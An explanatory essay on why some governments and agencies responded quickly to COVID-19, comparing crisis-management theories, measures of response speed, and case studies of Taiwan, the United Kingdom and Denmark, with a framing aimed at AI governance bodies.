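# Why some institutions acted fast in COVID-19: crisis management theories tested, and what AI governance bodies can build in advance

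## What a crisis response consists of and how its speed is measured

Crisis management is the work of preparing for serious threats, responding to them and recovering from them. *Crisis management in government* (Kuipers, 2022) traces the academic field of the same name to international relations, psychology, sociology and business administration. A standing question in the field is why some public bodies act within days of a warning while others with much the same information wait for weeks. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to answer it, because well over a hundred governments faced the same threat at nearly the same time. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, reached almost every country within a few months and had killed nearly two million people by the end of 2020, according to *Governing the Pandemic* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2021). How those governments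 fared also matters to institutions that have not yet faced a large crisis, including the institutes and regulators that governments have set up for artificial intelligence (AI).

Most of this research uses "crisis" to mean a perceived serious threat that calls for urgent action under deep uncertainty. The threat makes mistakes more harmful, and the urgency leaves officials without the time they would normally take to analyse, consult and bargain. The uncertainty extends to remedies as well as causes, and it can last. In 2020 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, complained of having to take all of the decisions with half of the knowledge.

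Boin and colleagues define a crisis by the threat that governing elites perceive, not by deaths or damage. A government will therefore not respond to a real danger that nobody in power has recognised, and it may overreact to a small one. Disaster researchers more often use an objective definition, under which a flood counts as a disaster whether or not anyone recognises it as one. A study of speed needs both definitions, because officials act on the threat they perceive, while the damage depends on the real one.

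Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and their co-authors divide crisis leadership into several tasks. Sense-making is turning scattered and ambiguous signals into a shared judgement of what is happening. Decision-making and coordination involve making hard choices and getting many agencies to act on them. In meaning-making, leaders explain to the public what is going on, what is at stake and what people should do. Closure is the return to ordinary politics, including the argument over who must answer for what, and learning is the revision of plans and institutions before the next crisis. The list varies a little between publications. *Learning from the COVID-19 crisis* (Boin, Lodge and Luesink, 2020) lists four tasks, the last of which is the "exit strategy" from lockdown. The tasks also overlap, since leaders have to keep making sense of a crisis long after their first decisions.

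### Why COVID-19 was a creeping crisis

Crisis research developed around sudden events with a clear starting date, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or the attacks of 11 September 2001. A creeping crisis builds slowly, and no single event marks its start. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes it with two variables that can change independently: the threat's potential to do damage, and the attention it gets from politicians, the media and the public. One of its examples is AIDS, which had been killing Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis, after the actor Rock Hudson died in 1985. A slow build gives authorities time to act, but they tend not to use it if they don't think time is short. Success against one visible symptom can also let attention fade while the threat keeps growing.

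Comparisons of how quickly institutions responded to COVID-19 rely on three dates. On 31 December 2019, the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, according to WHO's own timeline (WHO, 2020). On 30 January 2020, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alarm at the time. There were then 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. A week earlier, WHO's expert committee had split evenly on whether the outbreak met the criteria. On 11 March, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic.

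Many governments acted only after the third date, even though the Director-General said in his speech that the word "pandemic" did not change what countries should do (WHO, 2020). Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, was still annoyed about this two years later and told reporters that the January warning had been far more important than the March announcement (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Governing the Pandemic*, Boin and colleagues acknowledge that the virus moved somewhat faster than the word "creeping" suggests, but they argue that experts and leaders still had weeks to see it coming.

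### Four delays between warning and action

Response speed is measured by how much time passes, or how much the threat grows, between a warning and a given official action. This interval is easier to study in four steps, in which officials notice the threat, decide what to do, obtain the authority to do it, and carry it out. The steps roughly match the capacities that Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, expect of a well-run state: detecting a health threat, weighing the possible responses, drafting the legal and technical details, and organising enforcement.

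Germany's first weeks show how the time can go. The country had its first infection on 27 January 2020. At the end of that month the health minister, Jens Spahn, was still comparing the virus to flu. By mid-February Spahn was warning parliament that a global pandemic could not be ruled out, and some two weeks later he told the regional governments to activate their pandemic plans. The first restrictions, on large events, came on 10 March. Of the 43 days in between, then, about 19 passed before the minister voiced the danger in parliament, another 14 or so before he set the plans in motion, and the last ten before any restriction on public life. (Public statements are only a rough guide to what a minister privately believes.)

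Theory offers several factors that shorten or lengthen these delays.

- **Noticing** depends on sense-making, and that includes seeing whose problem it is: after the tsunami of December 2004, as Kuipers recounts, Sweden's foreign ministry was slow to grasp that finding and bringing home Swedish tourists in Thailand fell to it.
- **Deciding** depends on the evidentiary standard, the amount and kind of proof a body requires before it acts. A precautionary response, meaning early, broad and costly action before the danger is well established, needs less proof than a proportional one, which steps up targeted action as evidence accumulates.
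- **Obtaining authority** can take almost no time where a named office already has a pre-delegated power and a trigger, the condition or declaration that brings the power into use. Centralisation also helps, by reducing the number of people who must agree. Against this, the theory of threat rigidity predicts that threatened organisations take in less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar routines.
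- **Carrying out** goes faster with slack, which means staff, money, equipment or time beyond what normal work needs. Where slack runs out, officials can still improvise, that is, design an action while carrying it out.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. It can speed up any step that needs political agreement. The four delays can also overlap. For example, a ministry's lawyers can draft an order while its epidemiologists are still debating whether to use it.

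### Why a few days matter

Infections in an unchecked epidemic grow by a constant factor in each period. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(t/3) over t days, so a seven-day delay means about five times as many cases. A government that could have acted at 1,000 cases would face about 5,000 after one week of delay and about 25,000 after two.

The assumption is slightly pessimistic for the world as a whole in March 2020. *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (Ghebreyesus, 2020) reported that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks. This is equivalent to doubling every 3.8 days, or growing by a factor of 3.6 per week, though some of the rise must reflect wider testing. A delay in days has to be judged against the threat's growth rate, because a threat that doubled once a month would grow by only 18 per cent in the same seven days.

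### Three measures of speed, and how each misleads

The first common measure counts the days from a country's first confirmed case to the adoption of a given measure. This count is useful because it starts near the virus's arrival, though early infections can go undetected. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the Swedish strategy* mentions indications that some Europeans unknowingly carried the virus in December 2019. A country that tests little finds its first case late, which makes its response look faster than it was. A country that the virus reaches late also looks fast, since it has had weeks to watch its neighbours. The count cannot be applied to governments that acted before their first confirmed case, such as El Salvador, Libya and Myanmar, which were among 14 that closed their schools before reporting any cases. Cronert, in *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*,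 counted from the tenth confirmed case so that one infected traveller could not start the count, but the date of the tenth case also depends on testing.

Another approach is to count confirmed cases on the day of adoption, with a lower count meaning an earlier response. Toshkov and colleagues prefer this measure because confirmed cases were the figures ministers had at the time. They accept that the counts were far too low, but argue that the measure still works if countries with more confirmed cases also had more undetected ones. That condition seems too weak, because if capable governments also test more, they will record more cases at every stage and look slower than they were. This error would bias the results towards one of the study's findings, that more effective governments acted later. Large countries also accumulate more cases than small ones, so the study controls for population.

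The third measure starts every country's count on the same date, such as 31 December 2019 or 30 January 2020. Testing cannot distort it, but it ignores whether the virus had arrived. *Early school closures can reduce the first-wave of the COVID-19 pandemic development* (Klimek-Tulwin and Tulwin, 2020) points out that most European countries closed their schools between 11 and 20 March, but at very different phases of their epidemics. A country hit late can therefore look as slow as one that let an outbreak spread, even though it had much less reason to hurry.

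These choices can reverse a ranking. The table below shows the number of days to the first restriction in four countries, counted from three starting points, using the dates that Boin and colleagues give.

| Country | First restriction | Days since 31 December 2019 | Days since first infection | Days since first death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 March | 70 | 43 | 1 |
| Sweden | 11 March | 71 | 40 | 0 |
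| Netherlands | 12 March | 72 | 14 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 16 March | 76 | 47 | 11 |

Germany is fastest by calendar date, the Netherlands when measured from the first infection, and Sweden from the first death. Only the United Kingdom ranks the same on all three measures, in last place. Using case counts can also reverse a ranking. *To lockdown or not to lockdown* reports that Italy locked down on 11 March with over 12,000 recorded cases and France on 17 March with almost 8,000, so Italy was six days earlier by date but later by case count.

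Measured speed also depends on which event marks the end of the delay. The restrictions in the table are not equivalent, since Sweden's applied to gatherings of more than 500 people and the British one to events of more than 50. Even a single policy can be dated in more than one way. Toshkov and colleagues use the date of the announcement, which leaves out most of the delay in carrying out a measure. *The global viralization of policies* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote, 2021) uses the date of national closure, which for French schools was 16 March, nine days after the first provincial closures.

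### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

Subtraction is enough to compare four countries, but for larger comparisons researchers mostly use survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a patient dies; here the event is the adoption of a measure. For each day, the analyst estimates how likely the countries that have not yet acted are to act on that day. This likelihood is called the hazard. Survival analysis can also include countries that had still not acted when the study ended, because it uses the fact that they waited at least that long. An average of delays would have to leave them out or invent a date for them.

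A hazard ratio is how much a factor multiplies the chance that an event happens on a given day, if it has not happened yet. If a country has a 10 per cent chance of closing its schools on a certain day, a factor with a hazard ratio of 1.5 raises that chance to 15 per cent, a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to 5 per cent, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues studied when countries reported their first case after WHO's January declaration, and found a hazard ratio of 1.37 for epidemic preparedness. Countries one standard deviation higher on a preparedness index were 37 per cent more likely to report a first case on any given day. Because better-prepared countries tended to report a first case sooner, they will look slower on the first measure of speed, which counts from that case, than other countries that acted on the same date.

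A hazard ratio compares daily chances of acting, so it can't be read as a number of days. If the daily chance of acting never changed, doubling it would halve the average wait. But in March 2020 the chance was climbing steeply, as one government after another shut its schools. In the model of Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues, the hazard rises with roughly the tenth power of time since 31 December, so doubling it brings forward a closure due on day 77, the average in their data, by only about four and a half days. Even so, if cases double every three days, 1,000 cases become 2,800 in that time. Hazard ratios also describe associations, which need not be causes, and the simpler models assume each country decided alone, although governments were plainly watching one another.

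### A fast measure is not thereby a good one

Response speed doesn't measure whether the action was right, and in early 2020 governments had little evidence for judging that. Boin, Lodge and Luesink found a surprising lack of tested knowledge about distancing, masks and closures when governments adopted them. In 2006, experts convened by WHO had called forced isolation and quarantine ineffective and impractical. School closure became a common measure of speed because almost every country closed its schools on a recorded date, but the value of closing them is still disputed. *Back to basics*, a comparison of European measures, ranks school closure among the most effective for slowing the growth of cases but below the other measures for slowing the growth of deaths. In 2021, Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues thought it very unclear how much the speed of closure affected spread or lethality.

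The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes four tests for whether a precaution is proportionate: it must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how a society treats other risks. A measure adopted early can still fail any of these tests.

The case for acting early is stronger for lockdowns. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports the UK Covid Inquiry's estimate that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. If infections had simply doubled every three days, locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by about four fifths. The inquiry's lower figure is plausible because milder restrictions had already begun on 16 March and had probably started to slow the spread. But the inquiry's *Inquiry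 publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the UK's governments had done and failed to do before. In a survival analysis of lockdown dates, a government that contained its first cases in January and never needed a lockdown would count among the slowest.

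## Recognising the threat: why Taiwan moved in January 2020 and the United Kingdom lost February

Noticing a threat, the first of the four steps in a response, is hard because the early signs of a disaster usually look like the early signs of something smaller. The best-known account of how people judge such signs comes from the organisational psychologist Karl Weick. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) re-examines a 1949 wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed 13 firefighters. The crew had parachuted in expecting a "ten o'clock fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Still expecting this, they stopped to eat, and one man took photographs. By the time they realised they were wrong, the fire had crossed the gulch below them and they had minutes left to run.

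An expectation like this is a frame. In Weick's account, people usually start from a frame that experience has given them rather than from the evidence. They act on it, pick out the details that fit and find an ordinary explanation for the rest. They want a story plausible enough to act on, so they tend to revise it late. Weick's earlier article *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) adds that people learn what they are facing partly by acting, so those who wait learn less, and that people are quicker to see dangers they have the means to handle.

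The theory's weakness is that an analyst who knows the outcome can blame almost any late response on a bad frame. A fairer test compares governments that had the same warning but different frames.

### How a plan for influenza became a frame

The UK's pandemic plan was designed for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, too fast for contact tracers to keep up, so the planners assumed that a government could slow a pandemic but not stop it. The rest of their reasoning followed sensibly from that assumption. If the virus would reach most people anyway, tracing was useful only for the first few weeks, and a large testing system was unnecessary. Restrictions were meant to flatten the peak, so they belonged near the peak, and early ones would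 use up the public's patience.

In 2020 ministers and advisers applied this reasoning to a coronavirus. The executive summary of the inquiry's second report, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), traces the government's action plan of 3 March to the influenza strategy. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of outside and government scientists, was then advising ministers to delay restrictions until nearer the peak. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, also worried that people would tire of the rules. The inquiry found no grounding in behavioural science for this idea of "behavioural fatigue".

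Officials also did little testing under the plan, so they found few cases, only 39 by the day they published the action plan. The low count made the peak look distant, which gave them a reason to wait. Each step seemed to confirm the last, but all of them rested on an assumption about a different virus. This reasoning broke down on 13 March, when SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had estimated, perhaps thousands of new ones a day.

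Earlier successes made the frame harder to question. Most western countries had plans that had worked against SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003 and swine flu in 2009, as Boin and colleagues observed in their 2020 analysis of European responses. Dutch officials called their planning excellent, and the British action plan cited a "track record of success".

### Four limits on what governments could understand

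The same analysis names four reasons why governments stayed in the dark for so long.

- **Too little testing.** Many countries lacked laboratories or materials, and some chose to test only people with symptoms or in critical jobs.
- **Too little contact tracing.** Tracing needs many trained people more than it needs technology. The Netherlands and the UK gave it up early, while Germany pursued it aggressively.
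- **Experts without data.** Epidemiologists know how epidemics behave in general, but in early 2020 they had few facts about this one and filled the gap with models, whose results depend heavily on their starting assumptions. If each patient infects 2.1 others, one case leads to about 41 in the fifth round of infection. At 3.4 others, it leads to about 450.
- **Groups out of officials' sight.** Outbreaks among migrant workers in crowded dormitories surprised the authorities in Singapore and Germany.

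Because of these limits, policymakers turned to the one figure they trusted, the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. But that number reflected infections from perhaps two weeks earlier, and the epidemic had grown many times over by the time officials read it.

### Taiwan: a frame from 2003

Officials in Taiwan remembered SARS, which was also caused by a coronavirus from China and killed 37 people on the island in 2003. The government built a national health command centre the following year. On 31 December 2019 Lo Yi-chun, a physician at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, saw a post on a local internet forum about a SARS-like illness in Wuhan. The agency wrote to WHO and its Chinese counterpart that day, and began boarding direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers before they got off.

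In mid-January two Taiwanese experts visited Wuhan, and on 15 January the government made the new disease notifiable, so doctors had to report it. On 20 January it opened the Central Epidemic Command Center, one day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists at least 124 actions over the next five weeks, from border controls to mask allocation.

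Taiwan opened the centre under the Communicable Disease Control Act, which lets the health ministry do so, with the cabinet's approval, in response to epidemic conditions at home or abroad. The ministry therefore did not have to wait for a case in Taiwan. Once the centre is open, its commander can direct government bodies at every level as well as state-owned companies.

The comparison with SARS was not fully accurate either. People with SARS rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, so fever checks would have caught most people who could spread it, but people who felt well could spread the new virus. Taiwan's 14-day quarantine for arrivals covered much of this gap. Taiwan ended 2020 with seven deaths, and that success then shaped how it saw the threat. In April 2021 the government cut quarantine for airline crews to three days, when it had little testing capacity and few people had been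 vaccinated. The outbreak that began that spring killed more than 800 people.

### The United Kingdom: scientists meet, ministers wait

By the dates of its first meetings, the UK was only days behind Taiwan. The inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), records that Vallance convened a first precautionary meeting of SAGE on 22 January. COBR, the government's crisis committee, met two days later under the health secretary, Matt Hancock.

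| Date (2020) | Taiwan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the first domestic case | Boards flights, sends experts to Wuhan, makes the disease notifiable | Official assessment rates the risk to the population "very low" |
| 20–24 January | Opens the command centre; confirms its first case; bans mask exports | SAGE and COBR hold their first meetings on the virus |
| 6 February | Bars residents of mainland China | No comparable step |
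| Mid-February | Rations masks and runs quarantine | Neither COBR nor the Cabinet meets during the school holiday |
| 27 February – 3 March | Raises the command centre to its highest level | Prime minister chairs COBR for the first time; action plan published |
| 13–23 March | Bars most foreign visitors | SAGE revises its estimates; advisory measures, then lockdown |

The "very low" rating comes from the minutes of an advisory group on respiratory viruses, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). It was defensible at the time, and the criticism of the government concerns the weeks that followed. *Module 2 Report*, a statement by the inquiry's chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientific advisers knew that the virus had left China and that China had far more serious illness than it was reporting. Ministers knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent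 of the population would catch it.

The inquiry gives several reasons why the knowledge did not lead to action. The Cabinet Office and the health department assured the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that pandemic planning was robust. Johnson was optimistic by temperament, had other priorities and had seen earlier disease scares come to little. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied on London. The first discussions in Belfast and Edinburgh that the executive summary mentions took place only on 24 and 25 February respectively, under "any other business". Johnson first chaired COBR on 2 March, 40 days after SAGE's first meeting.

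Politicians' inattention is only part of the explanation, because experts shared the frame. The BBC reported the inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, yet scientific advisers had not recommended abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. The BBC also reported that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment. Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings accuses the inquiry of rewriting history on this point and says the experts advised against any serious restrictions.

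The European Union had a similar gap between its experts and its leaders. *Crisis Management Performance and the European Union* (Boin and Rhinard, 2022) reports that the EU's disease agency issued a threat assessment on 9 January, the day the early-warning system went into operation. Few national officials joined the health security meeting of 17 January, and on 29 January two commissioners briefed a nearly empty press room. Boin and Rhinard call this the warning paradox, in which specialists usually spot a threat in time but struggle to make politicians recognise it. They also found that the EU moved faster where it already had legal powers, such as over borders, which fits Weick's point about capacity.

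### What the lost weeks cost

The inquiry used a model from Imperial College London to estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Knock and co-workers in Neil Ferguson's group used data on the epidemic to estimate how fast the virus spread before and after each set of measures. They then reran the epidemic in the model with the measures on other dates, and one run produced the 48 per cent reduction in deaths. The inquiry subtracted the modelled deaths from the real ones to get its figure of 23,000, which implies a first wave of about 25,000 deaths instead of 48,000.

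In February 2026 the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the figure, since any model carries uncertainty. The office had also confirmed with Ferguson that the modelled scenario brought forward both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the broader finding, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He also noted that the academic paper had not made the scenario clear.

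The corrected scenario brings forward the voluntary measures as well as the compulsory lockdown. Moving the lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer lives. Because the voluntary measures moved too, they cannot explain why the estimate falls so far short of the four fifths that simple doubling would predict. Some other assumption must explain the gap, perhaps that people had begun to keep their distance before any official advice, or that outbreaks in care homes developed independently of the measures. The corrected scenario is still the more useful measure of slow recognition, since a government that had understood the danger a week sooner would probably have brought everything forward.

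Others reject the estimate outright. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, both at Oxford, argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Johnson called Ferguson "hysterical" in a newspaper column, The Independent reported. The statistician Simon Wood, with Wit and colleagues (2025), raises a more specific difficulty. They point out that deaths peaked on 10 April, earlier than policymakers had expected and only 18 days after the lockdown. If death typically followed infection by three weeks or more, infections had already peaked before 23 March, and voluntary measures had caused much of the slowdown. This weakens the case for the compulsory lockdown but strengthens the case for having taken milder measures sooner, which Hallett also thinks might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

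The estimate covers only the period to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that, because too much else happened afterwards, the inquiry does not suggest the UK's eventual death toll of 227,000 would have been lower.

### Did the memory of SARS make countries faster?

In Leiden University's *Why the western world was too late to respond to Covid*, Boin cautiously suggests that fresh memories of SARS could explain how Taiwan and South Korea responded. Taiwan is only one case, but Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou tested the idea across countries in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic: The Role of the SARS Imprint* (2021). They compared places that SARS had hit in 2003 with places it had not, using Google searches to measure public attention and records of official measures to measure government response. In the places with SARS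 experience, people searched for the new disease earlier, while it was still largely confined to China, and governments acted sooner.

The result fits Weick's theory, but the comparison is a weak test of whether the memory of SARS caused the faster response. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore account for 93 per cent of the 774 SARS deaths. They are also close to Wuhan or have heavy traffic with it, so they had more reason to worry in January regardless of their experience with SARS. Canada is a better test because it is far from Wuhan and lost slightly more people to SARS than Taiwan did. It announced the closure of its borders to most foreigners only on 16 March 2020. After SARS, Taiwan had put in place a statute, a command centre and a drill, and these probably mattered more than the memory itself.

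### The hindsight objection

Hindsight makes the warnings of January 2020 look clearer than they were. Even the inquiry's executive summary states that there were thousands of cases outside China by the end of that month, although WHO had counted 98 by then. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, responded to the inquiry by saying that mistakes were inevitable in such an uncertain crisis.

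The record of earlier alarms supports this defence. WHO declared five international emergencies between 2009 and 2019, for swine flu, polio, Zika and, twice, Ebola, and none overwhelmed the UK. SARS and bird flu had also faded. Jeremy Farrar, who then headed the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, drew the opposite lesson to Johnson from much the same history. In a memoir excerpt released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Farrar describes these outbreaks as warnings of what would inevitably come. Bird flu had killed roughly 60 per cent of the people who caught it in Vietnam, and Farrar thought it was luck that it had stopped at about 100 cases.

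The objection has limits, because some of the evidence in January was of a new kind. On 17 January, when China had confirmed 41 cases, Imperial College researchers estimated that Wuhan had about 1,700. They based this on three infected travellers detected abroad. Only about 3,300 of the 19 million people around Wuhan flew abroad each day. Assuming an infected person had about ten days in which to travel and be detected, three cases abroad implied about 3 × 19,000,000 ÷ (3,300 × 10), or 1,700, in Wuhan. Six days later China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, which no government had done for SARS or swine flu.

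The objection is strong against the complaint that nobody locked the country down in February, but much weaker against the complaint that the government failed to expand testing, plan for a lockdown or have the prime minister chair emergency meetings. Those steps would have wasted little if the virus had faded. Taiwan had responded to false alarms before, opening its command centre for bird flu in 2013 and for Zika in 2016, and closing it again each time.

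Failure to recognise the threat explains much of the UK's delay in February 2020 but little of its delay in October. By September the UK's governments knew the virus well and had better data, yet they delayed again. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

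### Choices for a designer, and signs of failure

An institution's designers must decide who may raise an alarm. Taiwan's alarm began with a physician reading an internet forum. Letting many people raise alarms catches more threats but also produces more false alarms, so it works only if a false alarm does little harm and nobody suffers for raising one. Advisers who share one plan will also tend to miss the same things. To counter this, the inquiry recommends planning for several scenarios and using red teams, groups whose job is to attack the prevailing view.

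The next choice is who receives the warning. In the UK it went mainly to the health department, which had also vouched for the plans, and the rest of government treated the virus as a health matter. Sending warnings directly to the head of government as well guards against this, though leaders who receive too many will stop reading them.

The actions that an alarm requires may matter most. SAGE and COBR could both meet without anyone having to act. A rule could require a written answer within days of an alarm, release money for testing, or oblige ministers to state what evidence would change their minds. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) describes clearer roles, two standing crisis committees and an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. These should help once ministers accept that they face an emergency, but do less to make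 them accept it. A separate plan for each risk could also repeat the influenza mistake if the next threat only superficially resembles one that was planned for.

While an institution is failing to recognise a threat, outsiders can check for several signs. Officials quote a low case count without saying how many people they have tested. The threat comes last on meeting agendas, or appears only on one department's. The evidence that the country is ready comes from the people responsible for preparing it. Advisers keep revising their estimates in the same direction, as SAGE had done by 13 March, but the planned date for action does not change.

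## Deciding how much evidence is enough: precaution against proof

A government that has noticed a threat must still decide whether to act before anyone can prove how serious it is. Acting on weak evidence may mean shutting schools and shops over a disease that would have faded anyway, but waiting for strong evidence lets the disease spread.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose officials think a threat has a probability p of being real. If it is real, doing nothing would cause a loss L, and acting would prevent that loss. Acting costs C whether or not the threat is real. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so officials should act when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. If an epidemic would cost a country €100 billion and a lockdown €4 billion, officials should act once they think the chance that the threat is real is above 4 per cent. They should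 therefore act on a 10 per cent chance, even though nine out of ten such threats will turn out not to be real.

This rule leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose that, if the threat is real, locking down today would still leave €2 billion of damage, and each week of delay would multiply that damage by five, as would happen if cases doubled every three days. Suppose also that officials who wait will find out for certain whether the threat is real, and will lock down only if it is.

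| Choice | Expected cost (€ billion) | If p = 10% | If p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down now | 4 + 2p | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Wait one week, then decide | p × (4 + 10) | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Wait two weeks, then decide | p × (4 + 50) | 5.4 | 27.0 |
| Never act | p × 100 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

When p is 10 per cent, officials should wait if the answer will come within a week, but act now if it will take two. If the answer will take two weeks, they should act once p reaches about 8 per cent. If it will take one week, they should wait unless p is above one third. Officials therefore need to ask how soon better evidence will arrive, as well as how good the present evidence is.

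The example makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the evidence will be conclusive. In an epidemic, much of the new evidence is further cases, so officials may not learn that the threat is real until it has grown.

Cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them. Expanding testing for €100 million would be worthwhile if the loss had a 2 per cent probability, even if testing prevented only a twentieth of it. A body that requires the same evidence for every measure will adopt cheap ones too late or expensive ones too early.

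Birch doubts that cost-benefit analysis is the right tool for a pandemic. The UK's advisers modelled a reasonable worst case but declined to say how probable it was. People also reasonably differ in their attitude to risk. Some would prefer four certain years of good health to an even chance of ten years or none. There may also be no common scale for weighing a child's lost schooling against an older person's life. The missing probabilities matter less than they seem to, because officials only need to know whether p is above or below the threshold. The other two difficulties are more serious, because they mean no expert can simply look up C and L.

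### Who makes the sacrifices

Baekkeskov and Rubin (2014), in *Why pandemic response is unique*, define precautionary and proportional strategies by who bears the burden. A precautionary response calls for sacrifices from the whole community for its vulnerable members, while a proportional one relies on vulnerable people to protect themselves or on infected people to keep away from healthy ones. Precautionary responses also usually start earlier, although timing is not part of the definition. A health service can isolate its first patients with little burden on anyone else, whereas closing every school early burdens everyone before the danger is clear. Cronert therefore used the speed of school closures to measure how precautionary a government was.

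Elected politicians have reasons to prefer precaution. Voters punish governments that handle disasters badly, and they see deaths more easily than the harm from restrictions, which is spread over many people and years. *Diverging sensemaking frames during the initial phases of the COVID-19 outbreak* (Rubin and de Vries, 2020) reports that in the spring of 2020 Danish news outlets updated a daily "scorecard" of infections and deaths and compared it with other countries'. Health experts, by contrast, answer to a profession that expects recommendations to rest on evidence. They also tend to believe that more data will reveal a better-targeted measure, and they are often right when there is time to collect the data.

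These are only tendencies, and Baekkeskov and Rubin argue that expert agencies may choose either strategy. They compared vaccine purchases in nine democracies during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The UK, Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway ordered enough for everyone, while the United States, Germany and Denmark did not. Order size did not correlate significantly with how soon the next election was due, which suggested to them that experts were making the decisions.

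The correlation is a weak test. With nine countries, its magnitude would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the observed value of −0.41 is in the direction the political explanation predicts, with larger orders where an election was near. The Danish evidence is more persuasive. A third of 952 news items about the virus mentioned the health agency, and fewer than one in a hundred mentioned the prime minister.

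### Denmark changes its rule of evidence

In 2020 the Danish prime minister's office took over, and an unusually full record shows how. A parliamentary inquiry obtained more than two million pages of the government's internal files on the crisis. Christensen and Mortensen (2023) used these files to reconstruct the decisions of January to March in *Coping with the unforeseen*. One of them had chaired the inquiry and the other had worked for it. Nobody took minutes in cabinet committees, so the files show what civil servants wrote but not what ministers said to each other.

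The Danish Health Authority led the response at first, under a 2013 plan for pandemic influenza. In January it told health workers to follow the existing guidelines for SARS and the related disease MERS. It rated the risk of cases in Denmark as very small and recommended no travel restrictions, citing a lack of evidence that they worked. Around 5 February it began comparing COVID-19 to flu. Until 24 February it said in its daily reports that China might still contain the outbreak. It also maintained that no strong data showed that people without symptoms spread the virus, although Denmark's disease control agency, the State Serum Institute, had told it on 31 January that they did.

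The permanent secretary of the prime minister's office, its most senior civil servant, had been asking for information since 21 January. She wanted plans for the worst case, and she ended an email on 11 February with "Hope is not a strategy." She and the authority were partly answering different questions, because the authority was estimating how likely an outbreak was (p) and she was asking how bad one would be (L).

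The authority also expressed p only in words. Rubin and de Vries think that ministers took "low risk" to mean no risk, and they note that a risk can rise from 5 to 20 per cent and still be called "low". In the example above, either figure would justify choosing a lockdown over doing nothing.

Denmark confirmed its first case on 27 February. On 6 March the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, appeared with the authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, to recommend cancelling or postponing events with more than 1,000 participants. Three days later the permanent secretary warned her colleagues that the danger was "doing too little too slowly". Recorded cases then jumped from 90 to 262 in a day. On 10 March the authority, which less than two weeks earlier had called the risk of an outbreak low, projected that the first wave might infect 600,000 people, a tenth of the population.

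On 11 March Frederiksen closed the schools and sent non-essential public employees home. In an email seven hours earlier, Brostrøm had advised against closing schools. Frederiksen said that the authorities had recommended the shutdown, but Christensen and Mortensen found that this was not the advice of a broad range of health and emergency authorities. The announcement had some support from the State Serum Institute, which the prime minister's office had by then made its main health adviser.

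Two days later the government closed the borders, with no health official at the press conference. Brostrøm publicly objected that there was no substantial evidence for closing them. Frederiksen replied that relying only on existing evidence would put too many lives at risk. On 14 March the health ministry's permanent secretary instructed Brostrøm by email to abandon the proportionality principle in testing policy and follow an extreme precautionary principle instead. The email concerned only testing, but ministers had already been applying much the same rule to schools and borders. That rule moved the burden of proof from those who wanted a restriction to those who opposed it, who now needed evidence that the country could do without it.

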